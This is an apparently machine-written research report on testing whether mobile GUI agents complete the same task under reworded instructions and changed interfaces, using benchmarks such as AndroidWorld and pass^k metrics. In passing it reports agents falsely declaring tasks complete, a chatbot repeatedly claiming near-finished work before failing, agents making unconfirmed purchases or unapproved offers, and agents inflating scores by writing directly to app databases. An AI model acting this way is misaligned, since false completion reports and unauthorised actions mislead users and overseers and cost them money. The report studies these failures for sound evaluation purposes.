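# Measuring the consistency of mobile GUI agents across paraphrased instructions and interface variations

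## What a mobile GUI agent does and what consistency means

A mobile GUI agent is an AI system that carries out a spoken or written request by operating a phone's graphical user interface (GUI) step by step. It receives an image of the screen and responds with taps, swipes and typed text. Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coati* that most phone apps offer no programming interface for other software to use, so an agent has to operate them through the screen.

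An agent is consistent if it still completes a task when the request is reworded or the screen looks different. For example, a consistent agent creates the same note whether the user says "make a note called groceries" or "I need a new note, call it groceries", and whether the phone has a light or dark theme. Researchers usually publish a success rate, the share of attempts that end in the correct state, for a single wording on a single screen layout. That figure doesn't show how well the agent would do if the wording or the screen changed.

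### One request from start to finish

Suppose the request is "Create a new note in Markor named groceries with the following text: milk, eggs." Markor is an open-source note-taking app for Android. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) uses requests of this form in its 116 phone tasks across 20 apps, and has since become the usual test for mobile GUI agents.

The agent starts with the request and a screenshot of the home screen. Its AI model outputs one action, such as "open Markor". Ordinary software performs that action on the phone, waits for the screen to change, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model with the request and some record of the earlier steps. The model then outputs a tap on the plus button. A box for the file name appears, and the next two actions type "groceries" and tap OK. When the blank note opens, the model outputs the text to type, then a tap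 on the save icon, and finally a declaration that the task is complete. A run is one such attempt, from a reset phone to the end. Ying and colleagues found that AndroidWorld tasks take about thirteen steps on average, and a wrong tap early on can make all the later steps fail.

Agents differ in the input they receive. Rawles and colleagues' agent, M3A, used the accessibility tree, a text listing of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen that Android maintains for accessibility tools such as screen readers. One version of M3A also received the screenshot with a number drawn on each element, so that the model could name a number instead of a position. After every action, M3A compared the screens before and after and wrote a short summary, which it kept as memory for the rest of the run. Many later agents don't use the tree. In *VenusBench-Mobile*, Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave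 the agents they tested only screenshots, so the agents had no other source of information when a screen looked unfamiliar.

To follow an instruction such as "tap the plus button", an agent has to decide that the plus button is the right thing to tap and work out where it is on the screen. The second step, turning a description of a screen element into the place to tap, is called grounding. In an end-to-end agent, a single model does both steps. It takes the request and a screenshot and outputs coordinates. Other agents split the work between two models. A large general-purpose model, the planner, writes something like "tap the round plus button at the lower right", and a separate grounding model converts that sentence into coordinates. Gong and colleagues tried both arrangements, running UI-Venus-72B on its own and using it as the grounding model for two planners, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

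Grounding is hard enough to cause failures by itself. Ying and colleagues had a vision model list every element on 14 phone screenshots, many of them from apps that draw their own buttons. The model found 51.7% of the elements and gave a tap point inside the right element for only 26.4%. The split between planning and grounding matters for consistency because a reworded request changes what the planner reads, while a rearranged screen also changes where the grounding model has to point.

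### Emulator, reset and verifier

Researchers mostly test these agents on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on an ordinary computer. AndroidWorld uses an emulated Pixel 6 running Android 13. Before each task, the test software resets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023, and task-specific code adds the necessary files, contacts or calendar entries. The apps are fixed versions that need no login and keep their data on the device. This setup is meant to start every run from the same known state.

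When a run ends, a verifier, which is a program or a model, decides whether it succeeded. For the note task, AndroidWorld's verifier looks for a file with the right name and text. For a text message, it searches the phone's message database. Neither check covers the steps the agent took, so an agent that opens the wrong menu, backs out and then creates the note still passes. Such checks suit consistency testing well because the correct file is the same whether the theme is light or dark and however the user phrased the request. A few AndroidWorld verifiers, such as the one for setting a timer, read the screen instead, so anyone who changes the interface has to make sure those checks still work.

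Checking the phone's internal state also catches errors that don't appear in screenshots. Ying and colleagues describe a brightness task in which tapping the end of the slider makes it look full but leaves the actual setting below the maximum. In a camera task, the viewfinder looks the same whether or not the agent has taken the photo. Testers also can't rely on an agent's claim that it has finished. When Ying and colleagues ran the open-source agent FinalRun, 14.5% of its declared completions were false.

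Some tasks leave no convenient record to check. For example, no database entry shows whether an agent circled the banana in a picture. When success depends on visual recognition or meaning, Gong and colleagues use a multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, as the judge. Rawles and colleagues avoided model judges, arguing that they are not fully reliable. This objection is stronger when measuring consistency, because a judge that errs more often on dark screens would make a consistent agent look inconsistent.

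### Where agents stand on AndroidWorld

In 2024 the best version of M3A, which used GPT-4 Turbo, completed 30.6% of the AndroidWorld tasks, while human testers completed 80.0%. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, February 2026) reported 100% for Minitap, a system that divides the work among six specialised agents. By October 2026 the top seven entries on the public leaderboard scored between 97.4% and 100%, each from a single pass through the tasks.

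These scores depend a good deal on the test's rules. AndroidWorld limits the number of steps for each task, typically to twice what a human needs, or about ten for a simple task. Ying and colleagues found that the released versions of rival agents allow for up to about 120. Under the official limits and using the same Gemini 3.8 Flash model, FinalRun and another agent, Midscene, completed about 59% of the tasks, compared with the roughly 90% their makers report. Coati, the agent Ying and colleagues built, completed 86.5%. Several of the rivals' published successes also came from writing directly into an app's database, bypassing the screen. A change of theme would not affect an agent that works this way, but its success would not show how it handles an interface.

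The software around the model also matters. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same Gemini 3.8 Flash with a fairly plain prompt, and it completed 72 of the 116 tasks (62%). The two set-ups differed in other respects, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to Coati's design, but a consistency result clearly describes the whole agent rather than the model alone.

Agents are improving quickly on some of the newer, harder tests. One of these, MobileWorld, has longer tasks that cross several apps. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that the model MAI-UI-235B scores 76.7% on AndroidWorld and 39.7% on MobileWorld. A month later, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reported 82.1% for a 27-billion-parameter model on the part of MobileWorld that agents complete through the screen alone. Scores can be much lower on physical phones. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports that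 one agent scores 82.6% on AndroidWorld and 42.0% on the paper's own test with real devices.

AndroidWorld varies its tasks by filling in names, dates and phone numbers at random. A random seed, a number that fixes those choices, makes a given set repeatable. M3A scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% on three seeds. These differences don't measure consistency, because creating a note called "recipes" and creating one called "groceries" are different tasks with different correct results. Interface themes and the data already in the apps do not vary systematically, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out. Rawles and colleagues also tested M3A on an older phone, a Pixel 5 with Android 12, where it scored 28.4%, well within the range across seeds. That is mildly reassuring, but the totals could be similar even if many individual tasks went from success to failure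 and as many went the other way.

### Three questions about reliability

The simplest test of consistency is whether the agent succeeds again when nothing changes, and often it does not. Ying and colleagues ran Coati three times on the same tasks with the same settings and got success rates of 89.7%, 87.1% and 82.8%. It completed 95 of the 116 tasks (81.9%) in all three trials, a lower rate than in any single trial. Lim and colleagues ran six models four times each. Qwen3-VL-8B completed 66, 61, 60 and 63 tasks, while MAI-UI-8B completed 60 every time, though not necessarily the same 60.

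Lim and colleagues fixed the seeds, the app versions and the emulator's starting state, and they trace the remaining variation to several causes. A screenshot may capture an animation partway through. Caches and lists of recently used apps carry over from one task to the next. The model's arithmetic can also shift, because the server processes requests in batches and a batch's make-up affects rounding.

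A second question, and the subject of this report, is whether the agent succeeds when the wording or the interface changes but the task does not. A base task is a goal with a fixed correct end state, such as the groceries note. A condition is one way of presenting every base task, such as in the original wording or in a dark theme, and a variant is one base task under one condition. A paraphrase is a rewording that asks for the same end state and gives the same information. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". An interface variation changes the look or layout of the phone or app but not the correct end state.

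Researchers define "consistency" differently. Rabanser and colleagues reserve the term for repeated runs under identical conditions and classify paraphrases under "robustness". Gong and colleagues use it for solving the same task under different conditions, which is the meaning used in this report.

Answering the second question requires an answer to the first. Coati's score fell by 6.9 percentage points between its first and third trials, although nothing had changed. If the third trial had used a dark theme, readers would have attributed the drop to the theme. The same problem affects single tasks. Suppose an agent completes a task in 80% of runs regardless of the wording, and the runs are independent. One run on the original and one on a paraphrase will then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Almost a third of such tasks would show a flip, meaning a success under one condition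 and a failure under the other, even though the wording had no effect.

The agent may also be interrupted, for example by a call while it is typing the note, a crash in Markor, or another app's pop-up covering the save icon. Gong and colleagues test such events separately from paraphrases and themes. Separate testing makes sense because the correct note is still the same, but the agent must also dismiss the call or reopen the app and pick up where it left off. A failure in these tests may mean only that the agent recovers badly from interruptions.

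Recovering from mistakes seems to be a separate ability. Lim and colleagues took 80 cases in which an agent had made a mistake partway through a task, and had other agents continue from that point. Two of these agents, FinalRun and MobileRun, both used Gemini Flash 3.0. FinalRun completed 66% of the tasks from a clean start, but only 44% when it started just after the mistake. MobileRun's completion rate fell less, from 79% to 68%.

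### The invariance test

A success rate is difficult to interpret by itself. If an agent completes 40% of a set of tasks, the agent may be weak or the tasks may be very hard, and a tester needs an outside reference, such as the human score on AndroidWorld, to tell which. Comparing two variants of one base task avoids this problem. Both versions of the groceries request call for the same file with the same text. If the agent regularly succeeds on one and regularly fails on the other, the tester can conclude that the wording made the difference without knowing how hard the task is. This is an invariance test, in which the tester changes something that should not affect the result and checks whether the result changes.

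The inference holds only if the two versions have the same correct result. "Make a note about groceries" would not qualify, because it doesn't specify the file name. An agent that fails every time would also count as consistent under this test, so success rates have to be reported alongside it.

The idea comes from software testing. In 1998, T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing for programs whose correct output is hard to check. For example, a tester may not know the sine of a given angle, but it must equal the sine of 180 degrees minus that angle, so a program that returns different values for the two has a bug. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues brought the approach to language models in 2020 with CheckList, a method that includes invariance tests. One such test changes the city in a customer's message to an airline and checks that the model still classifies the message's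 sentiment the same way. A sine program returns the same value every time it gets the same angle, but a phone agent may not repeat its own result, so a single mismatch between two variants is weak evidence until further runs of both confirm it.

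## Deciding how much reliability users need: why one failure in repeated runs matters

Suppose a phone agent succeeds 90% of the time and its owner uses it ten times. If the attempts are independent, all ten succeed with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance of at least one failure is 65%. The lowest of the top seven AndroidWorld scores in October 2026 was 97.4%. An agent that did equally well on its owner's requests would still have a 55% chance of failing at least once in thirty uses, about a month at one request a day. For a 95% chance of thirty uses without a failure, it would need a success rate of about 99.8% per use (the thirtieth root of 0.95).

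### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers summarise repeated runs of a task in two ways. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. Both equal the ordinary success rate when k = 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

pass@k comes from code generation, where a tester can generate k programs, try them all and keep one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for customer service, where a company can't pick the best of several attempts because each attempt affects a real customer. In their test an agent handles returns, exchanges and flight changes for a customer played by a language model, and a program compares the final database with the one correct result. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its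 pass^8 was only about 25%. The simulated customer's wording also varied between runs, so this pass^8 includes some effect of paraphrasing. On a phone, a tester can hold the wording fixed and measure the two separately.

To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n runs, and C(c, k) of those choices contain only successes. The estimate is therefore

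pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the matching estimate of pass@k is the average of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs and k is 3, four of the ten possible sets of three runs leave out the failure, so the estimated chance that three runs all succeed is 0.40. Cubing the success rate gives a higher estimate, 0.8³ = 0.51, but cubing is too high on average. If the true success rate is 0.8, five runs will sometimes produce five successes, for which the formula gives 1, and sometimes three, for which it gives 0.1. Over many such tests, the formula averages the true value of 0.512, while cubing averages about 0.585. For the five runs with four successes, pass@3 is 1 because any three of them include a success.

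The formula requires at least k runs per task. When n equals k, a task scores 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise. Coati succeeded in all three trials on 95 of 116 tasks, so its pass^3 is 81.9%. The Stability Pass Rate applies a similar requirement across wordings and themes instead of repeated runs.

### Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time

Suppose there are two agents, Steady and Erratic. Steady always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and never completes the other 20. Erratic has an 80% chance of completing any given task on each run. Both have an 80% success rate, but Steady's pass^5 is 80% and Erratic's is 33%. Erratic scores higher on pass@5, with 99.97% to Steady's 80%.

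After a few attempts, Steady's owner may notice that the agent can set alarms and write notes but can't crop photos. The owner can then crop photos by hand and leave the alarms to the agent. Erratic's owner can't predict which tasks will work. The agent may fail to set an alarm tonight even though it succeeded yesterday, so the owner has to check every time. This difference depends on people repeating tasks and learning which ones the agent can do. On five randomly chosen tasks, either agent would complete all five only about a third of the time.

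*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can learn where an AI fails. Online workers judged whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective. For each object, they could accept a recommendation from an AI called Marvin or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. In one version, Marvin erred on every small circle. One worker at first distrusted only the small red circles, lost money on the blue ones, and eventually worked out the rule. People learned Marvin's weaknesses better when its errors followed a simple rule and when that rule had few exceptions.

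Workers in this game also earn more when they can predict Marvin's errors. If Marvin is right 80% of the time and errs at random, accepting every recommendation earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average, no better than ignoring Marvin. A worker who knows exactly which 20% are wrong earns 3.2 cents per object. But the objects had only a few visible features, and workers generally did worse as the number of features grew. A phone owner has far more to keep track of, including the app, the wording and what is already on the screen. Steady is easier to work with only if a person can spot something its 20 failures have in common.

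### How far real agents fall short

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran the desktop agent Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work. The agent completed about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% in all ten runs. It succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 42% of the tasks, so a single attempt would have given a misleading picture of what it could do.

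Real agents fall somewhere between Steady and Erratic. We can place an agent by comparing its measured pass^3 with the cube of its average success rate, which is what pass^3 would be if the agent were equally likely to succeed at every task. The table's phone results come from Ying and colleagues, and its desktop results come from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues. Artemis is the strongest open-source rival that Ying and colleagues tested.

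| Agent | Test | Average success rate | Measured pass^3 | pass^3 if all tasks were equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coati | AndroidWorld (phone) | 86.5% | 81.9% | 65% |
| Artemis, screen access only | AndroidWorld (phone) | 77.6% | 69.8% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OSWorld (desktop) | 70.2% | 61.2% | 35% |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | OSWorld (desktop) | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19% |
| Kimi 2.5 | OSWorld (desktop) | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13% |

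All five agents are closer to Steady than to Erratic, so many of their failures recur on the same tasks. But three runs make an agent look more reliable than it is. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time has a 73% chance of completing it in three out of three runs, but only a 35% chance in ten out of ten.

Longer tests of newer models still find large gaps between completing a task once and completing it every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% in all 20 runs (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58.3%, but second on pass^20, at 46.9%, so someone choosing by the average would have passed over one of the most dependable models in the test.

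### What a failed run leaves behind

Erratic's pass@5 of 99.97% means that it almost always succeeds at least once in five runs. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* argues that retrying after a failure suits code but not agents that operate a screen. A tester can throw away a program that fails its tests, but a failed run on a phone may already have changed the phone. If the agent texts the wrong person, a second run may text the right one, but the first message has already been sent. Retrying Erratic until it succeeds takes 1.25 runs per task on average, so a hundred tasks would produce about 25 failed runs, any of which may have sent, deleted or bought something.

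The paper also objects that when a test always starts from the same state, a high pass@k can come from finding a sequence of taps that works once. A script could store one successful run for each task the agent completed in any of k attempts, then replay the same taps without reading the screen. If the test is fully deterministic, the script's expected score is exactly the original agent's pass@k. On MobileWorld, such a script scored 41.5%, while the model whose runs it replayed scored 32.7%.

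Office agents provide some evidence of how often failed runs do harm. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), the model Astra 6.2 max completed 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs (pass@3) and 50.0% every time. It completed 32 tasks in some runs and failed them in others, and pass@3 counts all 32 as solved. On 16 of those tasks, the agent did something in a failing run that the task required it not to do, such as making an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved.

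Similar failures have occurred in products. Rabanser and colleagues cite a purchase that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made without the user's confirmation. To prevent a related error, Ying and colleagues added a check to Coati. Before taps on buttons such as "submit", "send" or "pay", a model checks whether the screen shows every value the user asked for. On a physical phone, this check stopped an order for two copies when the user had asked for three. The agent could correct the number before placing the order, which is much easier than cancelling it afterwards.

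Retrying also requires someone to notice the failure. Coati audits its own claims that it finished a task, but 16 of the 299 claims that passed the audit (5.4%) were false. If everyday requests resembled AndroidWorld's tasks and an owner received thirty "done" messages, there would be about an 81% chance that at least one was false.

### How people react to failures

Phone agents are already on sale. Gong and colleagues name ByteDance's Doubao AI Smartphone and AutoGLM, and mention comparing prices across apps and booking travel as uses. They state that one failure among repeated runs makes the user's experience worse, but give no evidence from users. The available studies of people's reactions cover other tools, and voice assistants are probably the closest of these to a phone agent.

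Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, interviewed 12 users, collected 199 examples of failures and ran a survey. After a failure, people often briefly stopped using the assistant for that kind of task, then resumed. They regained trust through tasks they considered simple, such as playing music. They were also more forgiving when their own request was ambiguous, and tended to blame themselves. Anyone who relies on complaints to find paraphrase failures may therefore miss some, because some users may assume they worded the request badly.

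Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, used bids to measure how much errors reduce users' confidence in an AI tool. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, one, three or five of which failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, so raising the error rate from 10% to 50% lowered bids by only about a fifth. Participants may have tolerated the errors because the failed diagrams belonged to a hypothetical person and did not affect them.

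People who use agents for their own work also seem fairly tolerant of failures. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of failures. Those who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as less serious than those who had only imagined it, and were more willing to delegate again. However, the study recruited people who often delegate to agents, so it would have missed anyone who gave up after a bad experience. The ratings may also understate how much trouble failures cause. One participant threw away the agent's changes and redid the work by hand, but called the failure only "slightly serious". A Reddit user whose post was collected for the same paper complained that supervising the agent took several times longer than doing the job alone.

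Less reassuringly, Mittal and colleagues also found that participants generally expected more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice. Across 23 kinds of failure, the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61. If phone failures follow the same pattern, users will be more likely to notice that an agent played the wrong song than that it sent something to the wrong recipient.

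### When failures are acceptable

These studies support a reasonable objection to demanding 99.8% from every agent. Many phone tasks are easy to check and do little harm when they go wrong. If the agent plays the wrong song or leaves the phone in its light theme, the owner sees the mistake and fixes it in seconds. People may tolerate much more serious failures if a tool lets them do things they otherwise couldn't. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) includes an interview with a small-business owner who asked a chatbot to build an investor presentation. The chatbot repeatedly reported that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. Even such errors did not much change how people used AI if they felt it had extended what they could do.

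A chatbot's user can usually reject a bad answer before it has any effect. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that when an agent sends an email or modifies a file, there is also the question of whether it should have acted at all. For Rabanser and colleagues, how much reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person reviews its work. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works unattended. Coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because programmers could inspect the code before using it.

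A rough calculation shows that the reliability users need depends on how long a failure takes to fix. Suppose an agent saves its user 40 seconds when it succeeds, and checking the result takes 5 seconds. If the task is writing a note, fixing a failure takes another minute. With success rate p, the average gain in seconds is 40p − 5 − 60(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 65%. An online order might take the same number of taps, but if a failure means an hour spent arranging a refund, the 60 becomes 3,600 and the break-even point rises to about 99%.

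### Choosing k and a target

k should be the number of times a person repeats the task during a period in which even one failure would matter. That might be thirty for a nightly alarm over a month, or twelve for a rent payment over a year. The success rate needed per use is the kth root of the target chance of getting through that period without a failure. A 95% chance of twelve correct rent payments requires about 99.6% per payment, and a 99.9% chance requires about 99.99%. If the person asks for something different each day, pass^k on a single task is the wrong measure, because the chance of a month without failures then depends on the average success rate over the tasks that person requests.

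Confirming a success rate this high takes many test runs. An agent with a true success rate of 90.5% would pass thirty runs in a row 5% of the time. To show at the usual 95% confidence level that an agent reaches 99.8% on one task, a tester would need roughly 1,500 runs without a failure. Small tests are better at ruling agents out. A single failure in ten runs is strong evidence against a rate of 99.8%, since an agent that good would complete ten runs without a failure about 98% of the time.

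*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends more runs where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences, and advises setting the minimum acceptable results before testing. The same advice makes sense for phone agents, because a tester who chooses k after seeing the results can make almost any agent look better by reporting pass^3 instead of pass^10.

Failures that the user can't undo need a separate limit. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster, and they note that aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Testers of phone agents could likewise count wrong payments, messages to the wrong person and deleted files separately from minor errors, such as a missing word in a note. Testers can't practically do enough runs to show that such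 serious errors are rare enough for an agent to make payments unattended. Until better evidence exists, it is safer to have the agent ask the user to confirm before the final tap.

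## Writing paraphrases that leave the task unchanged

In an invariance test, a careless paraphrase that asks for something slightly different can make a reliable agent look inconsistent.

Even a low rate of paraphrasing errors can substantially lower an agent's consistency score. Suppose a tester writes five paraphrases of each task, and 5% of them accidentally change what the user wants. About 23% of the tasks then have at least one faulty paraphrase (1 − 0.95⁵). If the agent follows the faulty paraphrases as written and fails the check each time, its Stability Pass Rate (the share of base tasks it completes under every condition) can't exceed about 77%.

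### Choosing the task and listing its facts

The tester should check the original request before rewording it. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. One OSWorld task is to add a note to a slide. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that the model Kimi K2.5 reasonably added a comment, but the verifier checked for text in the speaker notes. A paraphrase of that request could easily favour one meaning or the other. A suitable base task has a single end state that a program can check, and people who read the request agree on what that state is.

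The next step is to list every fact the request must include. In *AmbiBench*, a test of 240 phone tasks across 25 apps, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) write this list first and derive the instructions from it. Their list for a McDonald's order is a Filet-O-Fish meal, a medium Coke Zero and no ice. For the groceries note, the facts are that the app is Markor, the note is new, its name is "groceries" and its text is exactly "milk, eggs". Some tasks also have limits, such as deleting last week's notes but no others. Each paraphrase must include everything on the list and add no other requirements.

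AmbiBench also avoids making an app's default setting the correct answer. If an app selects ordinary Coke by default, the correct order is Coke Zero. This precaution is useful in paraphrase tests too. Otherwise, if a paraphrase accidentally left out the drink, an agent could still get the right one by doing nothing, and the tester would not notice the omission.

Finally, a person should carry out each paraphrase by hand on the emulator and run the verifier on the result. The verifier should accept a correct result and reject a deliberately wrong one.

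### Who writes the rewordings, and who checks them

Language models can write paraphrases quickly. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five for each task. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) told a small model to keep all names, numbers and units and reword the rest of the question. A second model accepted the paraphrase only if correct solutions to both versions would give the same answer. The questions came from mathematics and general-knowledge tests, and each had one short answer. To judge paraphrases of a phone task, the second model would need the list of facts.

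It is safer to write every paraphrase directly from the original instruction than to paraphrase a paraphrase. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions for 50 programming tasks three, six or ten times in succession, and the agent's accuracy gradually declined. They consider the meaning unchanged throughout, but acknowledge that paraphrasing can subtly shift a task's requirements and that this is hard to check. The decline may therefore come partly from lost details.

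Human writers can follow the list more carefully, but those who know an app well may keep using the names in its menus. Real users' requests are more varied but often leave out facts. A tester can collect real requests, add the missing facts, and have a model write more in the same style.

Someone who hasn't seen the original instruction should check the paraphrases. A reviewer who knows that the note belongs in Markor may not notice that a paraphrase leaves out the app's name. Two reviewers can each read the paraphrase alone and write down what the phone should contain afterwards. The tester then compares their answers with the list. Each reviewer should see only one wording of a given task. The tester should fix or drop faulty paraphrases before running any agent, because someone who has seen the results may be tempted to find fault only with the paraphrases that the agent failed.

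### Kinds of rewording

Changing one thing at a time helps because some kinds of rewording affect agents much more than others. Changes in vocabulary can reduce performance the most. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) tested agents that move objects around a simulated house using text commands. They produced 6,554 paraphrases of 226 instructions, varying the words for actions and objects separately. Success rates fell by 21% to 52% relative to their original values, with one agent dropping from 95.8% to 61.8%.

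Most of the loss came from new names for objects, such as "put a novel in the end table" for "put a book in sidetable". Given a full list of the objects in the house, the 7-billion-parameter models matched nearly 80% of the new names correctly. But during a task, after seeing the right object, agents trained on the original instructions took it in over 90% of cases when the request used its original name and in only 20–56% when the request used a synonym. Kim and colleagues suggest that the agent can't tell whether an unopened drawer holds a better match. A phone agent could have the same trouble if the user asks for the "recycle bin" and the menu item is labeled "Trash". But these were small models, many of them trained on a few fixed sentence patterns, so leading phone agents may lose much less.

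Synonyms also need checking in context. "Novel" can replace "book" only if it still refers to the right object in the house. On a phone, "message" can't replace "email" if the phone has apps for both.

In the same study, changing the sentence structure or politeness did much less harm, as long as the sentence remained a clear request. Agents did about as well with "could you put a book in the sidetable?" as with the original. They did worse with questions such as "is the book in the sidetable yet?" and hints such as "the sidetable is currently missing a book". It is debatable whether these are paraphrases, since "no" is a correct answer to the question. If blind reviewers disagree about what the agent should do, the wording belongs in a separate test of indirect requests.

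Polite wordings are usually longer, and length alone can affect performance. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested whether nine language models followed instructions that specified an exact count. Lengthening the instruction lowered compliance by 6.7 percentage points, and moving the target later in the instruction lowered it by 18.2. The models were not agents, but these results are a reason not to add courtesies and move the file name to the end in the same paraphrase.

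Extra context also makes a request longer, and it may change the task. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà and colleagues (2026) expanded and shortened reasoning problems, reordered their facts, and placed them in academic or business settings. The most stable of the seven models gave stable responses only 79.6% of the time. A business setting may be harmless in a reasoning problem, but on a phone it could suggest a work calendar instead of a personal one.

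A paraphrase can reorder subtasks only when neither depends on the other. The subtasks in "Turn on Wi-Fi and set an alarm for seven" can be swapped, but reversing "Delete the note called groceries, then create a new one with that name" could delete the new note.

Zhang and Guo found that paraphrases and synonyms changed agents' answers 19.7 percentage points more often than reordering, new formatting and irrelevant added sentences did, after matching the amount of text changed. Part of this gap may come from faulty paraphrases, because small models wrote and judged the paraphrases while fixed rules produced the other changes, but they also checked the result with other writers and judges. Either way, an average over all kinds of rewording would depend heavily on how many of each kind the tester included.

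### Translating the request

A translation is a paraphrase only if the correct result stays the same. If a Spanish version of the groceries request also translates the note's name, the correct result is a different file. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a customer-service test that avoids this by never translating names, addresses or order numbers, and by keeping values in English where the agent's tools require it. Software then confirms that only the intended documents have changed. One condition adds redundant text to the Chinese prompt to make it as long as the English one, which helps separate the effects of language and length.

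The verifier may also need attention, because *BabelArena* (2026) warns that software built to read English answers may fail on other languages, whose word forms and word order differ. A verifier that checks for a file with a fixed name avoids most of this problem.

Translating instructions seems to affect agents that operate a screen. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a test of desktop agents, found that they did better with English instructions than with equivalent Chinese ones, especially when using Gemini 3 Flash. Gong and colleagues include Chinese instructions in their phone test. A comparison between instruction languages should keep the phone's own language fixed, because if the instructions and menus change together, either could cause a failure.

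### Changes that go beyond paraphrase

Dropping the app's name from an instruction can change the task. If a phone has two note apps, the agent can follow "create a new note named groceries" in either one, but the verifier may check only Markor's folder. Vague requests such as "make a note about milk and eggs" also have many correct results, and the verifier may accept only some of them.

Step-by-step guidance, by contrast, leaves the correct result unchanged. "Tap the plus button, type groceries and tap OK" still leads to the same note, but the user has done some of the planning. An agent that succeeds only with this version may understand ordinary requests but be unable to work out the steps in Markor. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) compares detailed and concise instructions as separate conditions.

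AmbiBench measures the effect of these changes with instructions at four levels of detail. "Detailed" instructions include the on-screen steps, and "Standard" ones give every requirement but no steps. "Incomplete" instructions leave out details such as the drink, and "Ambiguous" ones don't even identify the main item, as in "order a hamburger meal". The agent AutoGLM completed 65.2% of the tasks with Detailed instructions and none with Ambiguous ones. Calling this gap inconsistency would be misleading, because even a skilled agent couldn't tell from the instruction which burger the user had in mind. Two wordings can be paraphrases only if they are at the same level and contain the same facts.

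### One task in six wordings

The table lists the groceries request and five rewordings. Suppose the verifier requires a new Markor note named "groceries" whose text is exactly "milk, eggs".

| Wording | Request | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Create a new note in Markor named "groceries" with the following text: "milk, eggs" | |
| A | Make a new note in Markor called "groceries" containing this text: "milk, eggs" | Vocabulary |
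| B | I need a new note in Markor. Its name should be "groceries" and its text should be "milk, eggs" | Sentence structure |
| C | Hi, I'd be grateful if you could create a new note in Markor named "groceries" with the following text: "milk, eggs" | Politeness and length |
| D | Crea una nota nueva en Markor llamada "groceries" con el siguiente texto: "milk, eggs" | Language |
| E | Create a new note in Markor named "groceries" that lists milk and eggs | The required text |

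The quotation marks show where the exact text begins and ends. Without them, an agent might type a closing "thank you" into the note.

Wording E no longer specifies the note's exact text, but a quick reader would probably accept it because it keeps the app, the name and both foods. An agent could sensibly put "milk" on one line and "eggs" on the next, and the verifier would reject the note.

If a perfectly reliable agent does this in all ten runs of wording E and succeeds in all ten runs of every other wording, the tester sees 50 successes in 60 runs, with every failure under wording E. This looks like strong evidence of inconsistency, and the base task counts as a failure in the Stability Pass Rate. More runs would make the false conclusion look more certain. The tester might even wrongly conclude that the agent can't handle the word "lists".

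The mistake is visible in the notes, since all ten contain the same reasonable answer. A blind reviewer could have caught it earlier by describing a note with two lines. The simplest fix is to put the exact text back into wording E. The tester could instead let the verifier accept any list of the two foods, but would then have to apply the new rule to all six wordings.

### How much unreliability comes from ambiguous instructions?

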